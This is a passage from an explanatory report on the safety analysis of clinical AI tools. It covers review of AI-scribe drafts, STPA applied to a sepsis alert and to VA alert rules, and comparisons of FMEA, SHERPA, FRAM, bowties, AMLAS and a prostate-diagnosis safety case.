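| Examination findings | What she actually examined |
| Tests, referrals and follow-up | The orders in the record system |
| Symptoms and home circumstances | A few words she wrote down during the visit |

The edits clinicians make to AI drafts support this order. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edited passages from 200 notes. Of these, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders and 27% involved drugs. In one example, a draft listed the epilepsy drug Keppra as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed it to 500 mg. The last row of the table covers facts that AI scribes tend to leave out. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that scribes most often omitted social circumstances, normal findings and symptoms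 that patients reported.

To catch omissions, the doctor could write down any drug changes, allergies and worrying symptoms before she opens the draft. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI scribes, but it takes a few seconds and gives her an independent list to check the draft against. For replies to patients, she should read the patient's message and decide how urgent it is before reading the draft.

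### Sampling signed notes

A hospital also needs to know which errors remain after clinicians review AI-written notes. It can draw a random sample of signed notes from every clinician who uses the AI scribe, including notes that nobody edited. A second clinician compares the recording, the draft and the signed note. An error in the draft that the recording contradicts is a model error, and if it is still in the signed note, the review also failed. If the error appears only in the signed note, the clinician introduced it.

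The reviewer should listen to the recording wherever drugs or allergies come up, because the transcript may contain the same mistake as the note. Before the hospital starts using the scribe, it needs to arrange for reviewers to have access to recordings, with patients' consent.

Small samples give only rough estimates. If 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error, as at Davis, a sample of 200 would include about 11. If clinicians corrected seven of those before signing, the correction rate in the sample would be 64%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 85%. If reviewers found no serious errors in 60 signed notes, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 5%. The hospital should keep adding to the sample and look first at mistakes that have already reached a referral or a handover.

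### What edit rates can show

Vendors can easily report how much of each draft clinicians change. At Davis, doctors changed a median of 9.0% of words and left 14.9% of drafts unchanged. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

These figures don't show whether a doctor corrected the errors that mattered. In a 450-word note, changing "stop apixaban" to "stop aspirin" alters about 0.2% of the text. Rewriting a 45-word introduction for style alters 10% and may not make the note safer. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that clinicians also edit for legal and billing reasons and to suit their specialty. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a paper on AI-drafted discharge summaries, warns that edits can add new errors.

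When a clinician leaves an AI-drafted note unedited, the draft may have needed no changes, or the clinician may not have read it. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) identified four clinicians who accepted their drafts with almost no changes and 28 who changed them heavily. A hospital could use such differences to decide whose notes to sample more often, but not to judge who is careless.

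Changes in edit rates over time are more useful. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking the shares of heavily edited and unedited notes for early signs that doctors are becoming less vigilant. If the median edit rate fell from 9% to 4% after a software update, the drafts might have improved or the doctors might have stopped reading them closely. To tell which, the hospital would have to compare a new sample of drafts and signed notes with the recordings.

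## Analysing the tool and its users as a control system with STPA

Sampling signed notes finds errors only after staff have started using a tool. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way to look for dangerous situations before launch. The analyst identifies who or what controls each part of a patient's care, asks when each of their actions would be dangerous, and then asks what might lead them to take it in those situations. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed the method with her colleague John Thomas.

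### Why Leveson treats safety as a control problem

The anti-theft devices on the Washington State ferries worked as designed, but nothing kept the combined behaviour of devices, cars and ferries within safe limits. Leveson treats such accidents as failures of control and safety as a property of the whole system, much as a bicycle's stability depends on the wheels, frame and rider together.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (Harrington, 2025), a thesis that Leveson supervised, describes a death at a Tennessee hospital in 2017. A nurse meant to give a patient the sedative Versed before a scan, but gave vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. The electronic medicine cabinet had undergone a hazard analysis and the nurse had years of training. But nobody had looked as closely at how the two would work together when the unit was short of staff and the nurse was covering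 less familiar departments. The nurse did pick the wrong drug, but punishing or replacing one nurse would leave the next in the same position.

Analysts using STPA describe work as a set of control loops. For example, a doctor treats a patient, looks at the test results to see whether the treatment is working, and decides what to do next. The doctor is the controller, the treatment is her control action and the results are her feedback. Software, managers and regulators can be controllers too. Harrington lists four things that Leveson says every controller needs. For a doctor treating sepsis, they would be:

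- a goal, such as treating the infection quickly;
- a way to act, which here means the authority to prescribe;
- feedback that arrives in time, such as a blood pressure that isn't already two hours old;
- an accurate understanding of the situation, including the fact that a patient may have no alert only because nobody has charted her vital signs.

A more accurate sepsis score improves only one piece of the doctor's feedback.

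### Choosing the losses and hazards

In this hypothetical example, a hospital buys a tool that calculates an accurate sepsis score from each patient's record every 15 minutes. When a score reaches the threshold, the tool alerts a screening nurse, who covers six wards from an office. She checks the record and either phones the ward doctor or closes the alert. The doctor examines the patient and orders treatment, and a ward nurse gives it.

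The analyst starts with the losses, which are outcomes the hospital and its patients cannot accept. Here, the loss is that a patient dies or is seriously injured. The analyst then lists the hazards that could lead to that loss:

- A patient with sepsis does not get prompt treatment.
- A patient gets treatment that is unnecessary or unsafe for her.

The analyst also turns each hazard into a constraint that the system has to meet. For the first hazard, the constraint might be that every patient with sepsis gets antibiotics within an hour of the first abnormal readings. The hospital has to choose the time limit.

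Harrington advises against including equipment failures or individual decisions, such as a nurse ignoring an alert, in this list. Analysts who start with the causes they already suspect may never look for others.

The choice of losses and hazards also determines how much work follows. In *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a radiotherapy machine that follows a tumour as it moves. They included mental distress to patients or staff as a hazard, so even minor problems counted. They recommend limiting the losses to unacceptable outcomes and leaving out those that are merely undesirable.

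### Drawing the control structure

Next, the analyst maps who controls what and how each controller finds out whether an action worked. Analysts usually draw this as a diagram with the most senior controllers at the top, but a table can hold the same information.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital managers | Set the alert threshold and staff the screening post | Monthly counts of alerts |
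| Sepsis tool | Raises an alert | Vital signs and blood results in the record |
| Screening nurse | Phones the doctor or closes the alert | The alert, the record and the doctor's reply |
| Ward doctor | Orders tests and treatment | The nurse's call, an examination and test results |
| Ward nurse | Gives drugs and charts vital signs | The doctor's orders and the patient's condition |

Two gaps are already visible. The screening nurse never learns whether a patient got the antibiotics, so she can't tell when an alert is safe to close. The managers know how many alerts there were, but not how many patients were treated late.

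The analyst also has to decide whether an alert is advice or an instruction. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, faced this question when they applied STPA to a Dutch model intended to warn of sepsis in premature babies. A warning is feedback to doctors if they may disregard it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the tool controls their decisions and belongs above them in the diagram. A hospital could therefore change whether the tool controls treatment decisions by rewriting its policy, without altering the software.

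No control structure includes everything. Harrington compares one to an underground map, which distorts distances and leaves out most streets, though passengers can still use it to find the right station. The table above leaves out the laboratory and the pharmacy. If the analyst later finds that drugs arrive late, she can add the pharmacy and examine it in more detail.

### Listing the unsafe control actions

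An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. This can happen in four ways:

1. The controller does not take the action.
2. The controller takes it when it is dangerous.
3. The controller takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The controller stops it too soon or continues it too long. This applies only to actions that last for some time.

For every control action, the analyst considers all four ways it could be unsafe. Each entry names the controller, the action, the way it is unsafe, and the context. "The nurse closes an alert" is incomplete without the context, because closing an alert is harmless once the patient has had treatment. The table gives some entries for the constructed hospital and marks whether each could still happen if every score were right for the data the tool had.

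| Type | Unsafe control action | Possible if every score were right? |
|---|---|---|
| Not taken | The tool does not raise an alert when the record shows that a patient is becoming septic | Yes, if a server fault blocks the alert; a low score would be a model error |
| Taken | The tool raises an alert when the patient does not have sepsis | Rarely, for example if the laboratory files a blood result under the wrong name |
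| Taken | The screening nurse closes an alert when the patient has untreated sepsis | Yes |
| Too late | The screening nurse phones the doctor after the patient's blood pressure has collapsed | Yes |
| Stopped too soon | The screening nurse stops following up before the patient has had antibiotics | Yes |
| Not taken | The doctor does not order antibiotics when the patient has sepsis | Yes |
| Taken | The doctor orders an antibiotic to which the patient is allergic | Yes |

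A perfectly accurate score would prevent most false alerts and some missing alerts, but the problems in the other five rows would remain. The problem in the first row can arise from a model error or an interaction hazard, so the analyst can't classify it until she knows the cause.

### Working out why they might happen

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about, or how a safe one could fail to have its effect. Harrington uses a recent version of the method, devised by Thomas, that sorts the scenarios into four classes:

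- Controller: the controller gets correct information and still takes the unsafe action.
- Feedback path: the information that reaches the controller does not show the true situation.
- Control path: the controller takes a safe action, but it does not arrive or it changes on the way.
- Controlled process: the safe action arrives, but the process does not respond as it should. In this example, the process is the patient's illness.

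For every unsafe control action, the analyst writes one general scenario of each class, then adds the details that would make it believable on a real ward. The table gives these scenarios for a doctor who does not order antibiotics for a patient with sepsis, with an extra row for a model error. In the last two classes, the doctor orders the antibiotics, but the patient ends up as badly off as if the doctor had not.

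| Class | Scenario | Possible if every score were right? | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | The nurse reports the score and vital signs correctly, but the patient had surgery yesterday and the doctor blames the operation for her fever | Yes | A doctor who decides not to treat records another explanation and a time to reassess the patient; the tool reopens the alert at that time |
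| Feedback path | The nurse leaves a message for a doctor who went off duty at 8 p.m. | Yes | The phone system takes the doctor's number from the current roster, and an unanswered call goes to a second doctor after ten minutes |
| Feedback path | The score is too low, so there is no alert and nobody phones | No, this is a model error | Ward nurses phone about any patient who looks ill, whatever the score |
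| Control path | The doctor orders antibiotics, but the ordering screen marks them "routine" by default and the pharmacy sends them at 6 a.m. | Yes | Antibiotics for sepsis default to "give now", and the pharmacy confirms that it has the order |
| Controlled process | The patient gets the first dose on time, but the bacteria are resistant to the drug | Yes | The ward nurse repeats the vital signs after an hour, and the laboratory phones the doctor if the bacteria resist the drug |

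A hospital without the AI tool would face the same danger from resistant bacteria. The danger is still worth including in the analysis because staff may relax once the screen shows that somebody has dealt with the alert.

Harrington also suggests checking whether a controller might wrongly believe that a colleague has already taken a necessary action. In this hospital, the ward nurse and the screening nurse might each assume that the other has phoned the doctor, so the screen should show who phoned and when.

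Each requirement adds control actions that the analyst also has to examine. If the tool reopened an alert after the patient had received antibiotics, a second doctor might order another dose. Reopened alerts are also repeat alerts, which clinicians tend to dismiss. The hospital could let the tool reopen an alert only if no treatment has begun, and use stored scores to estimate how often alerts would be reopened.

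### Alert rules at the Department of Veterans Affairs

The best example of STPA applied to decision support that staff already use comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to military veterans. In *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined the rules that produce alerts in the VA's Oracle record system. People write these rules, for example to warn a doctor who orders two drugs that interact. The analysis did not cover models that learn from data, such as sepsis predictors.

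The MIT team looked at how the rules, the record system, clinicians, the health IT team and the clinical councils affected one another. The councils are groups of specialists who request new rules. The control structure also included vendors, regulators and managers, but the MIT team did not analyse them in detail.

One unsafe control action was the IT team's failure to fix a broken rule. In the scenario behind it, the team did not know about the fault because no clinician had reported it. In another scenario, an overloaded server skips some of its checks without warning anyone, so an alert never appears. A doctor might also type a drug into a free-text note, not realising that the software checks for interactions only among drugs entered in the proper field.

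A rule can work as intended and still cause problems. One of the VA's rules updates the weight used to calculate drug doses whenever staff weigh a patient. Staff on hospital wards value this because clinicians often forget to enter the new weight, but cancer doctors want the weight to stay fixed during a course of chemotherapy. If a patient is weighed at a routine appointment elsewhere and the rule updates her dosing weight, her treatment plan becomes inaccurate and staff have to review it again by hand. Testing whether the rule copies the latest weight correctly would not reveal this problem.

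From the scenarios, Thomas and colleagues identified seven systemic factors, meaning weaknesses in the organisation that could cause many different failures.

| Systemic factor | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Unused, delayed and missing feedback | Nobody routinely monitored false alerts, and detailed logs disappeared after 30 days |
| Reacting to problems instead of looking for them | The IT team learned of broken rules mainly when clinicians chose to report them |
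| Too few resources | Three to four people managed about 4,000 rules, and computing power was under strain |
| Inadequate oversight | Neither the vendor nor the VA carried out an effective hazard analysis, and the government did not appear to require one |
| Competing priorities | Specialties wanted the same rule to behave differently, as with the dosing weight |
| No clinical owner | Nobody was responsible for checking whether each rule still worked and still matched current guidelines |
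| Poor learning from past events | The IT team received no findings from investigations of harm, even when a rule was directly responsible |

The staffing figure works out at 1,000 rules for each of the four people on the team. Reviewing each rule for one hour a year would take more than half of each person's working time. The team was already busy building new rules and answering fault reports, so regular reviews were unlikely without more staff.

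The lack of a clinical owner probably made several of the other problems worse. Many groups assumed that the IT team owned the rules, but its staff had neither the time nor the responsibility to judge whether an alert was still good medicine. In a few specialties, such as pharmacy, experienced users sometimes took on the job informally. Thomas and colleagues recommend a formal owner for the rules, in a role that would continue through staff turnover and reorganisations.

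Because the logs were kept only briefly, the IT team could easily miss a slow failure. If a rule stopped working in March and a clinician noticed in May, the team would no longer have the detailed records from when it broke. VA figures showed that clinicians overrode about 90% of alerts. But these alerts included information messages whose only button was "OK", so the percentage is weak evidence that clinicians ignored warnings they should have acted on.

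The findings are specific enough to act on, but they don't establish how much STPA contributed. Many of the scenarios came from interviews with experts, who may have known about the missing owner and the short-lived logs before anyone drew a control structure. The team did not count how often each problem occurred or how many patients it harmed. Leveson and Thomas co-wrote the report, so it isn't an independent test of their method.

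Some of the lessons should carry over to learned models. A hospital needs an owner for a sepsis predictor as much as for a drug warning, and it needs to keep the predictor's logs for longer than 30 days. But the owner's job would be different, because a learned model may have no readable rule that she can compare with a guideline, as she would for a drug warning.

### AI that helps with diagnosis

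*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies STPA to AI that suggests a diagnosis and explains it to the clinician. It starts with five hazards, including clinicians relying too heavily on the AI, refusing to rely on it and receiving unclear explanations. It then derives 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios from five control actions. In one scenario, a clinician misreads an explanation that is technically correct but doesn't fit how she thinks about the disease.

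The results led to six design guidelines: the AI should explain itself clearly, show how reliable it is, answer requests for more detail, encourage neither blind trust nor blanket rejection, point out explanations that conflict, and avoid overloading the clinician. All six are sensible, though a designer who had read the research on automation bias could have written most of them without STPA.

The guidelines may be so familiar because of where the analysis started. "Clinician relies too heavily" on the AI describes one controller's behaviour, which by Harrington's rule is a cause, not a hazard. An analysis that starts from automation bias is bound to find it. Starting from "a patient with melanoma goes untreated" might also have revealed a correct diagnosis that nobody passed on to the surgeon. Hagiwara and colleagues also deliberately excluded poor data and algorithm failures.

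They built a prototype screen that shows how well different explanations of the same diagnosis agree. They tested the idea on 40 images of moles and melanomas by comparing heat maps from two methods, each marking the parts of an image that influenced the AI. The average overlap between the marked areas was 0.13, where 1 means they are identical. They propose prompting the clinician to look again when agreement is 0.4 or less. But the overlap varied little between images, so the prompt would have appeared for most of them, and clinicians would probably learn to ignore it. A second measure, based on recognisable features instead of areas of the image, averaged 0.70 and would trigger fewer prompts.

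The test involved no clinicians and did not measure whether the AI was wrong more often when its explanations disagreed. The screen's requirements come from a hazard analysis, but there is no evidence yet that the screen makes diagnosis safer.

### Radiotherapy with equipment from several vendors

In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff scan a patient just before treatment and adjust the radiation plan while she lies on the table. Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025) used STPA when Massachusetts General Hospital introduced a highly automated system for this (*Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*). Varian supplied the treatment system, Ethos, but Elekta supplied the hospital's cancer record system, so staff had to transfer some information between the two by hand.

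The team listed 119 control actions and 496 unsafe control actions. It judged that the hospital's existing checks would catch 257 of the unsafe actions, might catch 144 and would probably miss 95. It then looked for ways to prevent the other 239 or reduce their effects. For example, a therapist might forget to copy the instructions for positioning a patient from the record system into Ethos, or not know where to enter them.

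The most frequent causes were distraction or forgetting a step (20.1% of all causes listed), rushing (17.2%) and poor training (15.9%). The most common consequence was delay. The patient's organs can move while she waits, so the new plan may no longer fit her anatomy. The hospital began to certify staff for adaptive treatment, hold a short team meeting before each session and have a second physicist review the session afterwards. The team proposed automation least often as a remedy, partly because many of the problems came from people not reviewing what the software had already done.

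Foote and colleagues emphasise that most of the unsafe control actions came from interactions between users and the system, not from system failures. This is partly because staff were the only controllers in their model, so nearly every action on the list was bound to involve something a person did or didn't do. The percentages are shares of the possible unsafe actions listed, and do not measure how often staff forget or rush in practice.

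After more than 600 treatment sessions, the team had seen no unsafe control action missing from its list. That is encouraging, but the team kept revising the analysis during the first year of treatments, so the list was not purely a prediction. The team also could not measure whether the new checks reduced errors, because the analysis and the workflow changed at the same time.

### Time and effort

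STPA can produce more material than a hospital has time to read. The three analyses below counted their results in detail.

| Analysis | Control actions | Unsafe control actions | Loss scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagiwara and colleagues | 5 | 12 | 22 |
| Foote and colleagues | 119 | 496 | 2,026 mentions of 12 recurring causes |
| Hindmarsh and colleagues | 21 | 108 | 595 |

The numbers mostly reflect how finely the analysts divided up the work. They don't show that Foote's radiotherapy system is more dangerous than Hindmarsh's, or that either is more dangerous than an AI that diagnoses skin cancer.

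Hindmarsh and colleagues estimate that an experienced team would need 200 to 250 hours for an analysis like theirs, and they found the method hard to learn. They worked out remedies for only 61 of the 595 scenarios, and the hospital's existing practices already dealt with many of the others. Thirty-four of the 61 scenarios were not directly connected to the new motion-tracking system, so much of the benefit came from re-examining ordinary steps. One result was a plan to give therapists clear guidance on the tracking settings, because a therapist might assume the defaults suited every patient.

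A hospital can reduce the work by starting with one alert and adding detail only where it finds a problem. Hindmarsh and colleagues found that they could revise part of their analysis without redoing the rest. They also suggest that a hospital new to STPA should work with an experienced outside team, as the hospital in their study did. That team did most of the analysis, which saved the clinicians time, but outsiders may not know the ward's shortcuts.

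### No ranking by probability

STPA has no built-in way to rank scenarios by how likely or severe they are. Its advocates leave out probabilities because, as Harrington argues, calculations of human error treat decisions as partly random when they depend heavily on the situation. A nurse who misses one alert in 100 on a quiet morning may miss one in five during a handover, so a single error rate for "nurse misses alert" would mislead.

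That is a good argument against borrowing error rates from a textbook, but a hospital still has to decide what to fix first. Hindmarsh's team asked clinicians how interesting they found each scenario, favouring those that were new, specific to the tracking system, hard to prevent or not covered by existing checks. Recent experience with the machine influenced their answers. A familiar but deadly scenario could therefore rank low if staff wrongly believed an existing check would catch it. Foote's team ranked scenarios by whether existing checks would detect the problem. This is closer to what a hospital needs, but the ranking also relied on the team's judgement.

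A hospital could instead start with the scenarios that might kill a patient and use its own records to estimate how often each one happens. Suppose, with invented figures, that 12 of the last 100 urgent antibiotic orders went to the pharmacy as routine, while 2 of 100 calls went to a doctor who was off duty. The hospital should fix the ordering screen first, unless the misdirected calls caused much longer delays. A pharmacist and someone with access to the phone logs could find the real figures.

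### Missing scenarios and the need for human factors expertise

Working through every action in four ways makes omissions less likely, but it can't prevent them. Thomas and colleagues raise the possibility that trainees at the VA see different alerts from senior doctors. An analyst who didn't know about such a difference wouldn't write a scenario about it. Thomas and colleagues state that their lists are incomplete. Hagiwara and colleagues concede that no hazard analysis can be complete, yet also claim that theirs covers "the full space" of relevant failures between clinicians and AI. That claim is too strong, because nobody has compared their scenarios with what happens in a clinic.

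Another team might also produce a different list. Rismani and colleagues point out that analysts' values and assumptions affect what they include, and Foote and colleagues accept that other analysts might have reached different results. Having nurses, doctors, pharmacists and IT staff check the list should help, especially if some of them work nights.

To write good scenarios, analysts also need to know how people notice, remember and misunderstand things. Harrington argues that engineers without training in human factors often think they can spot such problems simply because they are human. An untrained analyst might write "the nurse forgets to phone" and recommend a reminder. A specialist would ask what else the nurse was doing, how the alert looked beside the others on her screen, and whether she had learned from past alerts that this one could wait.

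Harrington wrote prompts to help analysts without that training, such as asking whether the controller has met this situation before. She demonstrated them on a single case, the US system for overseeing over-the-counter laboratory tests. It is unclear how much they would help a ward team with no specialist to ask.

Describing relationships as control and feedback can also leave out how people work together. Rismani and colleagues say the method struggles to capture shared decisions and social influence. At Duke, for instance, an analyst could have drawn an arrow from the nurse to the emergency doctor and labelled it "phones about sepsis". The arrow would not show that the nurse had to choose when to call and what to say so that a senior doctor would listen.

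## Choosing among safety analysis methods

Staff have only a few hours for safety analysis, and STPA and FRAM are two of several methods they could use. Four of the others come up often in health care, and each starts from a different point.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the steps of a process in order and the ways each could fail. It scores each failure, often from 1 to 10, for how frequently it occurs, how severe its effects are and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number, and the team works on the failures with the highest numbers first. The table uses invented scores for the hospital whose screening nurse phones the ward doctor about sepsis alerts.

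| Failure | Occurrence | Severity | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse never opens a true alert | 4 | 9 | 7 | 252 |
| The nurse phones a doctor who has gone off duty | 2 | 9 | 5 | 90 |
| The nurse checks a patient who does not have sepsis | 10 | 2 | 1 | 20 |

If the team acted only on failures with numbers above 100, it would not address the misdirected call, although that failure is as deadly as the unopened alert. Teams can avoid this by also acting on every failure above a certain severity. The needless checks rank last, even though they may be the reason the nurse stopped opening alerts. The team could easily miss that connection because it scores each failure separately.

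The Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA) examines people's actions. Safety specialists first used it in the nuclear industry in the 1980s. The analyst breaks a job into small tasks and compares each with a standard list of 24 errors, such as omitting a check or passing on incomplete information. For every credible error, she records the consequences, the conditions that make it more likely and possible improvements.

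A bowtie diagram has one hazard in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The analyst draws controls on both sides, so a cause or consequence with no control is easy to see. For the hazard "a septic patient goes untreated", one cause is a call to a doctor who has gone home, and an up-to-date roster is a control for it. On the consequence side, repeating the vital signs every hour might show that the patient needs treatment before her organs fail. *Development and Piloting of a Software Tool* (Habli, Jia and colleagues, 2019) advises choosing a hazard that leaves room for controls on both sides. By that advice, a late diagnosis would count as a hazard, but a power cut would count as a cause of many hazards.

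Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a process for building a safety case for a learned model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, published the first version at the University of York. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its six stages. For a sepsis model, they might look like this:

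1. Scope: the developers name the hazard the model could contribute to, which is a septic patient going untreated because there was no alert.
2. Requirements: they turn this into something they can test, such as catching 80% of cases with no more than ten alerts a day.
3. Data: they show that the records used for training and testing resemble the hospital's patients and its charting habits.
4. Learning: they explain why they chose this model over the other candidates.
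5. Verification: they test the model on new data that includes plenty of difficult cases.
6. Deployment: they check that the model still meets the requirements on the hospital's own systems, and plan how to monitor it.

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the process with a driverless car that has to recognise stop signs. In the verification stage, they gradually add fog to the images until the model no longer meets its requirement. The developers of a sepsis model could similarly delay or delete vital-sign readings until it no longer caught 80% of cases.

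Paterson and colleagues state that AMLAS covers only the learned model, so developers must combine it with an analysis of the wider system. They designed it mainly for models trained on labelled examples, not for the language models behind AI scribes. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* adds advice for medical uses. One team applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and blood pressure drugs for sepsis. The team found it hard to define the scope and requirements, because clinicians, developers and safety engineers first had to agree on which treatments would be unsafe.

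### SHERPA and FRAM in the same surgical unit

*What kinds of insights do Safety-I and Safety-II approaches provide?* (Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues, 2024) used both SHERPA and FRAM to analyse how staff in a 54-bed surgical emergency unit in England responded when patients got worse after an operation.

The SHERPA analysis identified a credible failure at every step. A nurse phoning from memory might give the wrong patient's details, or a junior doctor might select the wrong patient on the computer. At night, there might be no senior doctor available. The suggested improvements were mostly familiar, such as adequate staffing, more equipment and better training.

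The FRAM analysis showed why staff departed from the schedule. Nurses sometimes delayed taking vital signs to let a patient sleep, or because another patient seemed to need attention more. A doctor who was worried about a patient might ask for more frequent readings and a call at a lower score than usual. The analysis also showed that staff who often raised unnecessary concerns could get a weaker response later.

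That last finding resembles alert fatigue, and a hospital about to install an automatic score would want to know about it. The SHERPA results do not include it, probably because a SHERPA analyst asks how each task could fail. A nurse who reports every worrying reading has not failed at her task, but her calls may still affect how doctors respond to later ones.

A serious weakness of the comparison is that only four people contributed to the SHERPA analysis, while the FRAM analysis drew on 31 interviews as well as workshops. Some of FRAM's extra findings may have come from talking to more people. The same researcher also carried out both analyses, so what they learned from one could have influenced the other. Sujan and colleagues say that their study can't show which method is better.

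Each SHERPA recommendation addressed a specific risk, which makes it easier to justify to a manager. The FRAM recommendations were broader, such as redesigning shared workspaces, and a project team may not have the authority to carry them out. One FRAM recommendation was to use machine learning to predict which patients would deteriorate. The unit would need to analyse the work again if it adopted this tool.

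SHERPA can also fill a gap in FRAM. SHERPA's standard list of errors includes doing the right thing to the wrong object, the kind of slip that the English infusion study left out, so an analyst using it would have considered that slip at every task. A hospital introducing an automated pump could use FRAM to study how nurses manage several infusions at once, and SHERPA to study the few minutes in which a nurse sets up the pump.

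### Comparing analyses in radiotherapy

Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025) reviewed 62 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*. Forty-eight used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and six used system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Only one study, by Pawlicki and colleagues in 2016, applied both to the same treatment. That team listed 132 failure modes with FMEA, and 83 unsafe control actions and 472 scenarios with STPA.

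The larger number doesn't show that STPA found more dangers, because an STPA analyst writes a separate scenario for each cause, while a single failure mode can have several causes. According to the review, the two methods can lead to different causes and remedies, but it doesn't list what each missed in Pawlicki's study.

Even when analysts apply the same method to the same machine, their totals can be very different, depending on how finely they divide up the work. Three teams, including the one at Massachusetts General Hospital, applied STPA to the Ethos radiotherapy system and listed 18, 119 and 496 unsafe control actions.

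The number of high-risk failures can mislead too. Some FMEA teams label the top 20% of their failures high-risk, whatever the scores. In a Chinese study that did this, the first analysis produced 25 high-risk failures, and a repeat produced 20, all new. The hospital may well have dealt with the original 25, but this method labels some failures high-risk however safe the department becomes. To find out whether a department has become safer, staff would need to count how often the failures occur.

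A US team also used FMEA to study software that outlines a patient's organs and plans the radiation treatment. The team listed 290 failure modes, of which 164 (57%) were not specific to the automated workflow. A hospital that analyses a new AI tool can therefore expect to spend much of its time on problems it already had.

### A safety case for a prostate cancer tool

Paige Prostate labels each digital slide of a prostate biopsy as benign or suspicious, highlights suspicious tissue and grades any cancer. The pathologist makes the final diagnosis. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) analyses the tool's use at one of three NHS trusts that were testing it.

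The analysts mapped the workflow and asked how each flow of information could be missing, unintended, early, late or incorrect. They identified eight hazards this way. Because they defined a hazard broadly, as a potential source of harm, their list includes model errors such as a false negative.

In five of the eight, the software correctly labels the slide as suspicious but then points to benign tissue, highlights too little, too much or the wrong tissue, or gives a grade that differs from the pathologist's. An accuracy test that checked only the benign or suspicious label would count all five as successes. A more detailed test could catch them, but only if it also checked the highlighting and the grade.

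The local analysis also covered a problem that a product test would be unlikely to include. The hospital did not want Paige Prostate to see patients' identities, so it removed them before sending the slides. This meant a result could return to the wrong patient's record. The hospital now creates a separate link to the results for each patient.

The safety case relies heavily on the pathologists. For four of the hazards, the only controls besides testing the model are training pathologists and instructing them to make the final decision. Experiments on automation bias suggest that neither is dependable. Over-reliance is not one of the eight hazards, probably because the team analysed the tool's output and not how pathologists respond to it. Two of the seven authors also worked for the company that makes the tool.

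*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) presents the results from the three trusts. The figures below come from *Robot-assisted biopsy*, a review that cites the study. Across 1,613 cases, using the AI as a second check changed the diagnosis or grade for 5.4% of patients, and for 1.3% the change could have affected treatment. When pathologists used the AI during their first reading, reports were ready an average of 30.1 hours sooner.

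The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) adds that pathologists ordered fewer extra stains, which help to show whether tissue is cancerous. This saves money, but the safety case lists those stains as a control against wrong labels. The pathologists may have skipped only stains they no longer needed, or they may have trusted the AI in some cases where a stain would have shown it was wrong. A hospital could find out by staining a random sample of the slides for which pathologists ordered no extra stains.

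The results show what happened when pathologists used the tool, but not how much the safety case contributed, because the study did not compare hospitals with and without one.

### Which methods can reveal which hazards

The table covers six hazards that can exist even when a tool's output is right. "Study" means researchers using the method have reported a problem of this kind in real work, though often in work that didn't involve an AI tool. "Reasoning" means the method's steps should lead an analyst to the hazard, but none of the studies described so far clearly shows this happening. Entries of "no" and "unlikely" are also based on reasoning.

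| Hazard | Accuracy test | FMEA | SHERPA | FRAM | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late data | No | Reasoning | Study | Study | Reasoning |
| Alert overload | Partly (study) | Reasoning | Reasoning | Study | Study |
| Unowned response | No | Reasoning | Unlikely | Study | Study |
| Over-reliance | No | Reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning | Study |
| Delay to unflagged patients | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | Reasoning | Reasoning |
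| Lost handover | No | Reasoning | Study | Study | Study |

Bowties and AMLAS are not in the table because both start from hazards that somebody has already found.

Accuracy tests only partly detect alert overload because they can show how many alerts each threshold produces, but not how staff respond to them. To detect the effect of late data, a tester would have to replay old records using the time staff entered each reading.

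The "study" entries for STPA are based on two analyses. The one at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) supports the entries for alert overload and unowned responses, and the one at Massachusetts General Hospital supports those for over-reliance and lost handovers.

SHERPA is a poor fit for cases where nobody is responsible for responding to an alert. The analyst works from a list of tasks and asks how a person might fail at each one, but a response that is nobody's job may never appear on that list.

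The evidence is thinnest for delays to unflagged patients. An analyst who follows one patient through a process will probably not think of another patient whose scan has moved down the list. She could use FRAM to treat the radiologist's time as a resource that both scans need, or STPA to include harm to other patients among the losses. But the studies that revealed this hazard used queueing theory, which they also used to estimate the length of the delay.

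### What accuracy tests add

An accuracy test can measure how often a model is wrong. But an analyst using STPA would write the same sentence, "the tool does not raise an alert when the patient has sepsis", for a model that misses one case in 100 and for the first Epic Sepsis Model, which missed 67% of cases at Michigan.

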